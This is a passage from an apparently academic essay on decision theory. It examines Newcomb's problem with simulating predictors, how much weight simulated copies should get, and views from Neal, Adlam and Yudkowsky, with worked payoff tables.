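Drescher is less sure what happens when agents know their own leanings. Someone inclined to one-box who sees the million might become more confident of being the original, which would make two-boxing more attractive. The four histories suggest that this effect is limited. An agent certain to one-box can be in only the first or last row of the table, and in each of them one simulation and one original see the million. Its credence in being a simulation falls to 1/2, but the expected gain from one-boxing is still $499,500, so its choice is self-consistent. Two-boxing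 isn't self-consistent, because an agent certain to take both boxes would see the million only in a simulation, where it would have a strong reason to switch.

### Newcomb insurance

Self-consistency is harder to achieve when the agent can bet on the predictor. In the Newcomb insurance problem, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed discussed in 2014, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time, but the agent knows the predictor is more accurate than that.

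| Agent's strategy | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory and is sure that it is the original can't settle on a strategy. Whatever the prediction, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". This leaves the two strategies that bet "wrong". If the agent leans towards taking both boxes, it concludes that the predictor probably foresaw this, so taking one box looks better. If it then leans towards taking one, taking both looks better again.

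Once the agent has taken its boxes, it should abandon the strategy it chose and bet "right", because the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. If it anticipates this and considers only the strategies that bet "right", it ends up $50 worse off than it could have been, whatever the prediction. Ahmed used this result against a familiar argument for two-boxing, that a one-boxer could always have done better.

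Neal replies that no predictor could create this situation without simulating thoughts in detail. He imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches between them, and a timer that makes the current number final at an unknown moment. An agent caught in the cycle keeps pressing the button, so its choice is effectively random. It is indifferent between the two remaining strategies only if it assigns probability 1/2 to the predictor having foreseen one-boxing. But if the final choice is unpredictable, a predictor who foresees one-boxing half the time is right only half the time, and the problem requires an accuracy above 75%. A predictor who sorted people into categories still couldn't tell when someone would press a button, since that could depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. The argument applies only to agents who reason in this way, but Neal finds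 a version without them uninteresting because the problem is meant to test their reasoning.

If the predictor does simulate the agent, causal reasoning gives a different answer. Suppose the agent has even odds of being the simulation and expects its counterpart to take one box and bet "right". Doing the same pays the original $125 either way. Suppose the agent instead takes both boxes and bets "wrong". If it is the original, it gets $175. If it is the simulation, it causes the predictor to leave the box empty, and the original loses its bet and ends with −$75. The average is only $50, so the agent takes one box and bets "right". Neal finds that this is the only self-consistent strategy without randomising.

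Some randomised strategies are also self-consistent. An agent could always bet "wrong" and take one box three times out of four, which pays $87.50 on average. This policy is unstable, because even a slight chance of betting "right" makes it better to take one box and bet "right". A similar mixture becomes stable if the transparent box holds a small sum. With $40, for example, the agent takes one box 65% of the time and averages $99.50. Neal chooses the stable policy with the highest expected payoff, which is still to take one box and bet "right" for $125. That bet also looks correct when the agent comes to make it, so the later choice agrees with the plan.

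This resolution depends much more on the simulation's weight, w, than the choice in Newcomb's problem does. In the version with an empty transparent box, switching to both boxes and a "wrong" bet gains $50 if the agent is the original and costs $200 if it is the simulation. If the predictor follows its simulation exactly, Neal's strategy is self-consistent only if w is at least 1/4. An agent that gave a rough simulation a weight of 0.2 would expect to gain about $8 by switching, and would be back in a cycle that only randomising could end.

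Neal doubts that such an accurate simulation is possible. If the agent keeps reversing its decision, even a tiny error could be magnified, so the simulation would have to reproduce even the agent's attempts to choose at random. He wonders whether a simulation that faithful would be a separate being from the original. If it were not, a single subject would both determine the prediction and place the bet, and the four strategies would pay $125, $75, $25 and −$25, in the order of the table. The agent would still take one box and bet "right", without needing to ask whether it was the original or the simulation.

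## Deciding without any weight for copies

The rules so far are all meant to settle how much a model counts. Some philosophers and decision theorists think an agent doesn't need to know this, either because none of the beliefs it needs depend on the number of copies or because it can choose well without asking which candidate it is.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal's 2006 paper proposes a method called full non-indexical conditioning, which leaves out indexical facts. These are facts about which person, place or time is yours, such as "I am the one in the white room." The agent updates on everything it remembers, however trivial, but only in the form "someone in the universe has exactly these memories."

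He shows why the detail matters with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely. Everyone tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some participant got that sequence, the probability of 20 participants rises from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that this participant has your age, your schooling and your taste in music. Any one participant has a tiny probability, ε, of matching all of that, so the chance that someone among n participants matches is about nε. Updating on the full description therefore makes 20 participants about 20 times as likely as one, and the probability of 20 rises to 9.5%.

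Thirding gives the same result, and Neal shows that the two methods agree as long as exact duplicates are very unlikely. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, small details make Beauty's experiences on the two days differ. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, for example. Tails leads to two wakings, which give her exact experience two chances to occur, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Neal supports this answer by adding a Prince, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands. If the Prince finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she was certain to be awake after tails and only half as likely to be after heads. Beauty has the same information, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree.

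Exact duplicates are different because if two runs are certain to have the same experience, the second adds nothing to the chance that someone has it. The table applies Neal's method to the earlier example of an agent who thinks a predictor's machine is equally likely to run her model once or twice, assuming that the original and the first model each have an independent probability ε of having exactly her experience.

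| How the second run differs from the first | Chance that someone has her experience if there is one run | Chance if there are two runs | Her credence that there are two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2ε | 2ε | 1/2 |
| Only in a fly that crawls up or down at random | 2ε | 2.5ε | 5/9 |
| In many small, random ways | 2ε | 3ε | 3/5 |

Adding hardware that only repeats the same computation doesn't change the agent's credence, so the method handles redundancy well. It handles small changes less well, because a difference as small as a single fly makes the second run count for half.

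The method breaks down in a large enough world. Neal estimates that human brains could hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories. A second person with your memories would become likely only if the universe were larger than its observable part by nearly that factor. In a universe far larger still, someone has your memories whatever else is true, so conditioning on that fact gives you no information. A reading of 2.7 K would no longer be evidence about the background radiation, which was Bostrom's objection to counting identical experiences once. For now, Neal advises ignoring infinity, as everyone does in daily life. He doubts that local questions could depend on whether the universe is infinite or only unimaginably vast.

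When comparing universes below that size, the method strongly favours the bigger one. If one theory implies 10^24 galaxies and an equally plausible rival implies 10^12, the method gives odds of a trillion to one for the first. Neal admits that most people find this unreasonable, but replies that nobody has a sound basis for assigning prior probabilities to such theories.

### Where Neal's even odds come from

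Full non-indexical conditioning concerns what the world contains. An agent who already knows that the predictor runs one simulation of it learns nothing more from this method about the number of candidates, and still has to ask which one it is. Neal's 2006 paper gives no odds for the answer. In 2026, Neal assumes even odds because nothing the agent knows, including its own decision, indicates whether it is the original or the simulation. With three simulations, he gives each of the four candidates a probability of 1/4, so he counts them separately at this stage.

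His earlier method could give the even odds when the candidates' experiences differ slightly. "The person who saw the fly crawl upwards is the model" is a claim about the world that doesn't use "I". If the original and the model were equally likely to have exactly these experiences, the claim has a probability of 1/2. If a rough model was only half as likely to have them, the probability is 1/3, the same as for a model with a weight of 0.5.

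Fractions therefore return, but they now measure the chance of having a particular experience instead of physical resemblance. An agent would rarely know that chance, so the test of ignorance remains a problem. Neal assumes that the decision is no evidence either way, which avoids trouble with self-consistency, but only by excluding models that copy two-boxers better than one-boxers.

### Adlam's case against self-locating credences

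In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm, you may not know what time it is. Biological processes determined when you woke, and each possible time belongs to a different way the world might be. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty, and evidence about your sleep can make one credence better than another. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates exist in the same world and have the same experiences, like Dr. Evil and his duplicate. Beyond the physical facts about both men, no process determined which one is you. Adlam argues that nothing then constrains how you divide your credence between them, except perhaps the laws of probability.

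Part of her argument is about how these credences affect decisions. In a case she adapts from the philosopher David Albert, researchers make five copies of you and destroy your original body. They give the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, keep them in comas for a year, and feed each in proportion to its number. On waking, before noticing how heavy it is, each copy bets on which number it has. The copies can't tell themselves apart, so they all bet the same way. If you want the highest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If you care more about heavier copies, they should bet on 10. The two bets differ only because of what you want, even though the first looks like the result of equal credences and the second like the result of credences proportional to mass.

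More generally, if you give the winnings of copy i an importance of c_i, the credence that serves your goal is

p_i = c_i / (the sum of c over all the copies).

In a purely self-locating bet, choosing the goal fixes the credences, so there is nothing left to investigate. Someone who wants to win money on an ordinary bet, such as a coin toss, still has to find out whether the coin is biased.

Adlam also rejects the principle that indistinguishable candidates deserve equal credence. Suppose someone drops a needle on a wooden floor. The probability that it crosses a crack depends on whether we treat all angles or all vertical distances between its two ends as equally likely. The way the person drops the needle determines which is right. But no process assigns a person to one copy or another, so nothing determines whether to divide credence equally per mind, per kilogram or in some other way.

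Adlam uses the same distinction between superficial and pure uncertainty against Elga's argument about Al. When the researchers wake only one man, a coin toss has settled who he is, so his uncertainty is superficial and he can reasonably assign heads a credence of 10%. When they wake both, part of the uncertainty is pure, and Adlam denies that the credence from the first case still applies.

The philosopher David Builes defends equal credence by arguing that if you lean towards being one candidate, your twin leans towards being the same one, so the two of you must disagree about who is who. Adlam answers that disagreement is a sign of irrationality only if there is a single rational credence.

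A harder case for Adlam is a group of a thousand indistinguishable observers, one of whom is a simulation. On her view, you could rationally be 99% confident that you are the simulation. If none of the thousand were simulations, you could be certain that you weren't one, and it seems odd that a single simulation should make so much difference. Adlam replies that the certainty could rest on a separate belief that no simulation could have experiences like yours, which a single counterexample refutes. This makes her position consistent, but most of us would think that someone who knew the numbers and was still almost sure of being the simulation was mistaken.

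### What Adlam's view implies for a predictor

Some people argue that we are probably simulations, because simulated people with our experiences may greatly outnumber real ones. Adlam concludes that the numbers don't settle this, and that a high credence and a low one are both permissible. If so, a causal reasoner facing a predictor that runs an exact duplicate of it could give the duplicate any weight w from 0 upwards. It may take one box if it picks a weight above 0.001, and both if it picks a lower one.

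Adlam doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, but her account of betting suggests a way to choose credences in it. In her example each copy collects its own winnings, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the original collects, and every candidate wants the original to get as much as possible. The agent could therefore adopt whichever credences lead to the best result for the original. It would be using them as a tool for reaching the best advance policy, so nobody would have to defend them as beliefs.

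Her view also keeps duplicates from distorting beliefs about the world. She recommends dividing credence among possible worlds first, and only then among the candidates inside each one. If a predictor's machine might do its work twice, the agent therefore shouldn't consider this more likely just because it finds itself thinking. In that respect the view passes the test of redundancy, and the agent's ignorance of the hardware can't make its credence irrational. But the view doesn't settle how confident the agent should be that it is the model.

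Even a small difference between copies can determine whether evidence constrains their credences about which one they are. Adlam imagines two copies who wake with dyed hair, one blue and one green, before either has seen a mirror. If one dye makes the eyes sting, the copy with sore eyes can ask whether the observer with sore eyes has blue hair. That is an ordinary question about the world, so evidence about dyes can constrain the copy's credence, which nothing would constrain without the sting. Neal's simulated people, whose experiences differ a little from the original's, would mostly have credences that evidence constrains, while exact digital duplicates would not.

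### Choosing for every place the procedure runs

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) has the agent treat its decision as the output of an abstract computation, much as a sum has one answer however many calculators compute it. If the predictor's model runs the same computation as the original, the two give the same output. The agent compares the results of each possible output, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box without needing to know whether it is the original. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed this approach into functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome.

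This differs from choosing the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum itself helps protect against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Learning that you had decided to chew gum would be bad news, but the gene doesn't depend on the output of your decision procedure, so timeless decision theory recommends chewing. Yudkowsky also notes that an agent able to commit in advance would have a reason to commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but no reason to commit to avoiding gum.

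Soares's example of a weaker predictor shows how functional decision theory differs from the simulation argument. Suppose the predictor models only how the agent weighs one box against two, and not the whole person. The model has no childhood memories, no room to look at and no hands. An agent that can see its own hands knows that it isn't the model, so the simulation argument no longer gives it a reason to take one box, and a causal reasoner takes both. Under functional decision theory the agent still takes one, because the prediction depends on the same decision procedure as its choice.

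Redundant runs cause no difficulty either, because three identical runs that vote count as one procedure. One-boxing gains $999,000, as with a single run, whereas a causal agent that counted the three runs separately expected to lose $250. Self-consistency is also easier, because the agent never holds the model's choice fixed while varying its own.

Degrees return when the model is rough. It might skip a step in the agent's reasoning or round off a probability, and it is then unclear whether it runs the same procedure. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that the model's output will match its own whichever act it chooses, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. One-boxing gains

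s × M − k.

With s = 0.6 and a sure sum of $500,000, the gain is $100,000. The fidelity rule gave $62,500 when the predictor always follows a model with the same s. The fidelity rule divides the gain calculated here by 1 + s, so the two results always have the same sign.

This fraction is the probability that two computations agree about one question, so its meaning is clearer than that of fidelity. Someone could estimate it by giving both similar problems. But agreement alone isn't enough, as the gum example shows. Library records might match people's choices quite well without anything in the library reasoning about boxes. So the theory needs a standard for when two different programs run the same procedure, and that may be as hard to state as a measure of resemblance.

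Functional decision theory also requires the agent to consider what would happen if a fixed computation produced a different output than it does. For a deterministic program, this is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. Until someone supplies rules for such reasoning, an agent can't always tell how much of the world would change along with its output.

### Choosing the advance policy directly

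An agent can also leave out both the candidates and the procedure, and simply find the probability of one-boxing, p, that gives the highest value of

V(p) = M × F(p) + k × (1 − p).

An agent that doesn't randomise only has to compare p = 1 with p = 0. It takes one box if M × (F(1) − F(0)) is greater than k. At the usual stakes, it takes one box if the predictor fills the box more than 0.1 percentage points more often for a committed one-boxer than for a committed two-boxer.

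The predictor's hardware matters only if it affects the predictions. The answer is the same whether the predictor runs one model or a hundred, and whether its wires are thick or thin, as long as F is the same. The direct method also avoids the bad self-consistent policies that some agents got stuck with when they used self-locating credences.

However, the agent still has to know F, and may not be able to infer it from the predictor's record. Neal examines a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and nearly all such students take both boxes, so Neal points out that she can work out that her opaque box is empty. Cassandra's overall record suggests that F(1) is 0.99 and F(0) is 0.01, which would mean that one-boxing gains $979,000. But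 the contestant's policy doesn't affect her answer to Cassandra's question, so F is the same for her whatever her policy, and one-boxing loses $1,000.

Even an agent that knows exactly how the predictor works may not know which F to use. Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would one-box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and initially think the two equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical should then be 80% confident that the majority chooses as she does. If F includes this kind of evidence, F(1) − F(0) is 0.6 and one-boxing gains $599,000. If F includes only what her policy causes, it is flat and one-boxing loses $1,000. Neal takes both boxes, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents and two-boxers always leave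 with $1,000 more. Someone who reasons about shared procedures would have to ask how many people think as she does, which is again a matter of degree.

The direct method also drops the requirement that a policy still look best to the agent when it acts. In the poisoned-wine problem, a person who follows the best advance policy refuses a glass that she knows is safe. Yudkowsky observes that a causal reasoner would choose to bind himself to one-boxing before the predictor examined him, and would later wish he could take both boxes. Once bound, he has no decision left to make, but someone who first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them had no chance to bind himself, and needs another reason to follow the policy he would have chosen earlier.

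## Where the views part, tested on one predictor

At the usual stakes, nearly every way of counting a single model leads the agent to take one box. With a smaller prize and a larger sure sum, the rules' disagreement affects the choice. Suppose the opaque box holds $1,000 or nothing and the transparent box holds $600. The predictor is right 90% of the time about agents who are certain of either act, and the dependence function is the straight line F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. In advance, one-boxing is worth $900 and two-boxing is worth $700, the sure $600 plus a 10% chance of $1,000.

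The predictor runs one imperfect model of a human agent. Its machine does each step twice to guard against faults and contains a hundredth as much active material as a brain. The agent knows all this. One-boxing has the higher expected causal payoff when w × d × $1,000 exceeds $600.

### What each rule recommends

Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that the predictor's errors happen after the model has chosen. Under this assumption, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if the model one-boxes and 0.1 if it two-boxes, so the model's influence is 0.8.

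| Rule | Weight (w) | Influence (d) | w × d × $1,000 | Gain from one-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs count once | 1 | 0.8 | $800 | $100 | One box |
| Runs count separately, and the predictor uses one output | 2 | 0.4 | $800 | $67 | One box |
| Runs count separately, a mismatch leaves the box empty, and the agent expects to one-box | 2 | 0.9 | $1,800 | $400 | One box |
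| The same, but the agent expects to two-box | 2 | −0.1 | −$200 | −$267 | Both boxes |
| Weight by material | 0.01 | 0.8 | $8 | −$586 | Both boxes |
| Weight by fidelity of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | $560 | −$24 | Both boxes |
| Weight by fidelity of 0.7, and the predictor always follows the model | 0.7 | 1 | $700 | $59 | One box |
| Slope rule | Not unique | 0.8/w | $800 | $200/(1 + w) | One box |

If the predictor uses only one run's output, counting the runs separately doubles their total weight but halves their average influence, so the agent's choice stays the same. Bostrom would count only one mind anyway if the machine merges the duplicate results at every step.

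If the predictor compares the two outputs and leaves the opaque box empty when they differ, the result depends on what the agent initially expects to do. The outputs never differ, but a causal reasoner that counts the runs separately treats the other run's choice as fixed. If it expects the other run to one-box, two-boxing would cause a mismatch and cut the chance of a full box from 0.9 to 0. If it expects the other run to two-box, one-boxing would cut the chance from 0.1 to 0. The agent therefore does best to match the choice it expects from the other run. An agent that initially gives one-boxing a probability above 40% will settle on one-boxing, while an agent that starts below 40% will settle on two-boxing and average $700.

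This agent reasons as if F(p) were 0.9p² + 0.1(1 − p)², which would be correct if the two runs randomised independently. But they always make the same choice, so the true F is still a straight line, and two-boxing is never the better policy.

The fidelity rule gives two answers because a 90% record has more than one explanation. If an accurate model chooses and the predictor then makes mistakes, the influence is 0.8, and a weight of 1 matches the slope of F. But the predictor might always follow a model that shares the agent's policy 80% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, in which case the influence is 1 and a weight of 0.8 matches the slope. A fidelity of 0.7 is wrong in both cases, although it happens to lead to the better act in the second.

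An agent that holds the all-or-nothing view of rough copies takes one box if it can't distinguish the model's experience from its own, and both boxes if it can. An agent that compares policies directly doesn't need a weight and finds that one-boxing gains $200. If the sure sum were $1, which would give it the usual ratio to the opaque prize, even the material rule would favour one box.

The next table applies the four tests to each rule. Its last column shows which acts are self-consistent in this case.

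| Rule | Redundancy | Small changes | Ignorance | Self-consistent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs count once | Passes | Fails | Fails | One box |
| Runs count separately | Fails | Passes for small differences between runs | Fails | One box, or either act if a mismatch empties the box |
| Weight by material | Fails | Mostly passes | Fails | Both boxes |
| Weight by fidelity | Leaves open how to count identical runs | Passes unless the formula is steep | Fails | Both boxes if d = 0.8, one box if d = 1 |
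| Slope rule | Act is steady, but credence isn't fixed | Act is steady if F is, but credence isn't fixed | Agent needs the slope of F but no facts about hardware | One box |

No rule gives the agent a steady credence on every test. The slope rule comes closest to giving a steady choice, but only by leaving the credence unspecified.

### Is weight a fact or a device?

The material rule gives the model a weight of 0.01, while the slope rule allows any weight from 8/9 upwards for an agent that is certain of its act. These numbers conflict only if both are meant to describe the same thing. If weight is a fact about the world, people can be wrong about it, and it can't change just because the agent faces a different decision. If weight is a device for choosing well, the agent can use any weight that leads to a good choice, as long as it adjusts the influence to match.

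The slope rule's weights look like a mathematical device, because very different weights fit the same predictor. With a weight of 8/9, the agent's credence that it is the model is 8/17. With a large enough weight, that credence is almost 1.

In the version of the problem of the twins Dorothea and Theodora without the confusing drug, Cooper and colleagues show that Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of her at each of two awakenings. Theodora then follows the majority of the simulations with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. With six simulations and one original, Dorothea's credence that she is the original is only 1/7. But Theodora is an ordinary person who reasons in a similar way, and nobody would conclude that three Dorotheas exist inside her whenever she wakes. The credence of 1/7 helps to justify a policy, but it is hard to accept as a belief about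 who Dorothea is.

There is also a case for treating some weights as facts. Bostrom's argument about the background radiation depends on most observers seeing the true temperature, and Schneider and Olum's argument about the Higgs boson is similar. If weight were only a device, a physicist with unusual goals could apparently choose to give most of her credence to being one of the few misled observers. Adlam would accept this credence as permissible if the observers all exist in one world and have the same experiences, but most scientists would not.

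Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle the matter. A thousand trials would include a thousand originals, but either one thousand or two thousand models, depending on how we counted the doubled runs. A theory of consciousness could supply the number of subjects, but we would still need a reason to make credence proportional to that number.

Such a theory could matter more if it implied that the model had no experience, because the agent could then rule out being the model. Neal would treat the predictor like one that sorts people into categories, and take both boxes. Schneider and Olum compare observers left out of the count to philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that behave just like conscious people but have no experience. They think any argument against the possibility of zombies also counts against excluding an observer whose experience you can't distinguish from your own.

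### May credence depend on hidden hardware?

The stronger objection is that the amount of material in the predictor's machine affects neither the agent's experience nor the prediction. It isn't enough to object that the agent can't inspect the machine, because beliefs often depend on facts the believer can't check. A patient may have to take a doctor's word for how common a disease is, and still use that figure to judge how likely she is to have it.

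Suppose an agent that weights by material thinks the machine is equally likely to contain a hundredth of a brain's material or twice a brain's material. F is the same in both cases. The average weight is about 1, so a thirder takes one box and averages $900. The predictor then offers the agent and the model the same sheet listing the machine's specifications. If the machine is small, the agent switches to taking both boxes and averages $700. Reading the sheet therefore lowers its average winnings from $900 to $800.

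By its own calculations, though, the agent should want to read it. Before reading, it expects to gain about $148 from being able to switch if the machine turns out to be small. A rule that gives this value to information with no bearing on the prediction is a poor guide for dealing with a predictor.

A defender could reply that the sheet is informative, because an agent that learns the machine is small also learns that it is almost certainly the original. The original always gets $600 more by taking both boxes, and the lower average appears only when we compare policies. This reply is consistent, but it needs an independent reason to believe that a small machine makes the agent more likely to be the original.

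Hardware could also affect beliefs unrelated to predictors. The doomsday argument holds that humanity is unlikely to have a long and populous future, because such a future would make us unusually early among all the people who ever live. Schneider and Olum observe that if the redundancy in a brain made each human count many times, we might be typical after all, even if far more minds later ran on efficient computers. They find this way of counting unattractive because it would make the inefficiency of our neurons a reason to expect a longer future.

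Another objection is that a model couldn't wonder about its own hardware. It draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's response to the idea that we might be brains in vats. What a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, so when a simulated person says "computer", she refers to the simulated computers in her world. Her statement "I am a computer simulation" would then be false, because she isn't running on one of those. Schneider and Olum reply that she couldn't detect this difference in meaning, so she still couldn't tell which kind of being she was. They add that if a mind had recently been copied into a computer, its words would presumably keep their earlier meanings. A predictor's model is such a copy, so it can ask about its hardware.

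A convincing theory of why the number or quantity of experiences depends on material would support the material rule. Bostrom's reason to care about hardware isn't about how much of it there is, and the argument from program length depends on how the programs search. Without a better argument, the agent has little reason to cut the model's weight to a hundredth because it uses a hundredth of the material.

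### Should we judge a rule by its policies?

The material rule looks bad in this case because it leads to a policy worth $700 when another is worth $900. A causal reasoner may object that this comparison assumes evidential decision theory. Critics of two-boxing often make the comparison by asking "Why ain'cha rich?", meaning why two-boxers usually leave with less if they are so clever. Neal traces this challenge to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

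Neal rejects this challenge when the predictor sorts people into categories. He compares it to a story in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A non-smoker could ask a smoker with cancer why she is dying if she is so clever. The smoker could reasonably answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, and that refusing a cigarette wouldn't have removed it.

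Neal also discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor relies on a gene that influences people's choices. After the predictor has filled the boxes, you can pay $500 to learn which variant you have. Pollock thinks you would rationally take both boxes whatever the result, so you should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed replies that choosing before the test is a different decision from choosing after it, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only if you haven't taken the test. Assuming that the difference doesn't matter would beg the question against evidential decision theory, though Pollock's side can accuse Ahmed's of begging the question too.

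The accusation has less force when the predictor scans the agent and runs a model of it. If the agent commits to one-boxing before the scan, that commitment causes the model to one-box. A causal reasoner judging policies at that point therefore also values one-boxing at $900 and two-boxing at $700. Cooper and colleagues point out that causal and evidential advance values are the same if the agent judges policies from a point where all the dependence is causal. A causal reasoner who learns about the boxes only after the scan, when it is arguably too late to commit, still expects to gain $100 by one-boxing if it gives the model and the original equal weight, so the two standards agree in this case.

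The two sides disagree when the predictor has the same F but only sorts people into categories. The advance value of one-boxing is still $200 higher, but Neal would take both boxes. Both sides agree that one-boxers receive more on average, so more data on winnings wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They disagree about whether that average gives an individual a reason to one-box when nothing she does can change her category.

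Even someone who judges rules by the policies they support can't demand a rule that always supports the best policy. The poisoned-wine problem shows that no theory can do this if it gives no credence to situations that can't occur. Allowing such credence doesn't solve the problem either. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any theory covering a certain class of simple problems, there are problems in which every policy that gives each act some probability is self-consistent, though some of these policies are worse than others. This happens even when the dependants behave almost exactly like copies of the agent. The policy standard can still favour one rule over another for a particular kind of predictor.

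### Can someone steer an agent by adding hardware?

If hardware affects an agent's choice without affecting the prediction, someone can exploit this. Suppose a company supplies the sure $600 and keeps it whenever an agent takes only the opaque box. Under the material rule, the agent does this if the machine contains more than 75% as much material as a brain. The company could therefore keep its $600 by paying for thicker wires until the machine had more than 75 times its present material.

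That change would help the agent in this case, because one-boxing is the better policy. But if the sure sum were $900, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 in advance and one-boxing $900. A machine with 1.2 times a brain's material would lead the agent to take one box, because 1.2 × 0.8 × $1,000 is $960, which is more than the sure $900. The company would keep its $900, and the agent would be $100 worse off on average.

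Buying more machines doesn't have the same effect if the predictor consults only one of them. A hundred of the original machines would have a total weight of 1, but the average influence of each would be 0.008, so the product w × d × $1,000 would still be $8. An agent that weights by material would therefore still take both boxes, even though its credence that it is a model would rise from about 1% to 50%.

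Separate machines can sway an agent that adds their weights without dividing their influence. With two identical runs, the product is $1,600, so the agent would turn down a sure $900. How the machines are connected can also affect the choice. If an agent already leans toward two-boxing, adding a check that empties the box after a mismatch can keep it two-boxing. Adding two runs for a majority vote can remove a causal reasoner's incentive to one-box.

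The company might not need to buy any hardware. An agent that can't inspect the machine has to rely on what other people say about it, so a convincing forged invoice for thicker wires could have the same effect as installing them.

An agent that keeps w × d equal to the slope of F is safe from this kind of manipulation, as long as it knows the slope. Someone could still change its choice by making the predictor less accurate. At 80% accuracy, one-boxing and two-boxing are both worth $800 in advance, and below that two-boxing is better. But the agent has a good reason to respond to a change in accuracy, because accuracy affects each policy's expected payoff.

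Someone who believes that weight is a fact could accept steering as an unwelcome truth. If each of the 99 copying machines in Schneider and Olum's example counts as an observer, their owner can raise the simulated person's confidence in having one of the two experiences from 50% to 99%. Anyone defending this result would have to show that the new machines add observers.

Adding machines can also give an agent a good reason to change its choice if the models themselves can be harmed. Suppose the predictor consults one of 21 identical models, and the company inflicts pain on every model that one-boxes. The agent would pay $10 to prevent each pain. If the models count separately, the pains total $210, more than the $200 advantage of one-boxing, so the agent should take both boxes. If they count once, there is only one pain, and the agent should take one box. Comparing policies directly doesn't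 avoid this problem, because the agent still has to know how many pains to include in each policy's value.
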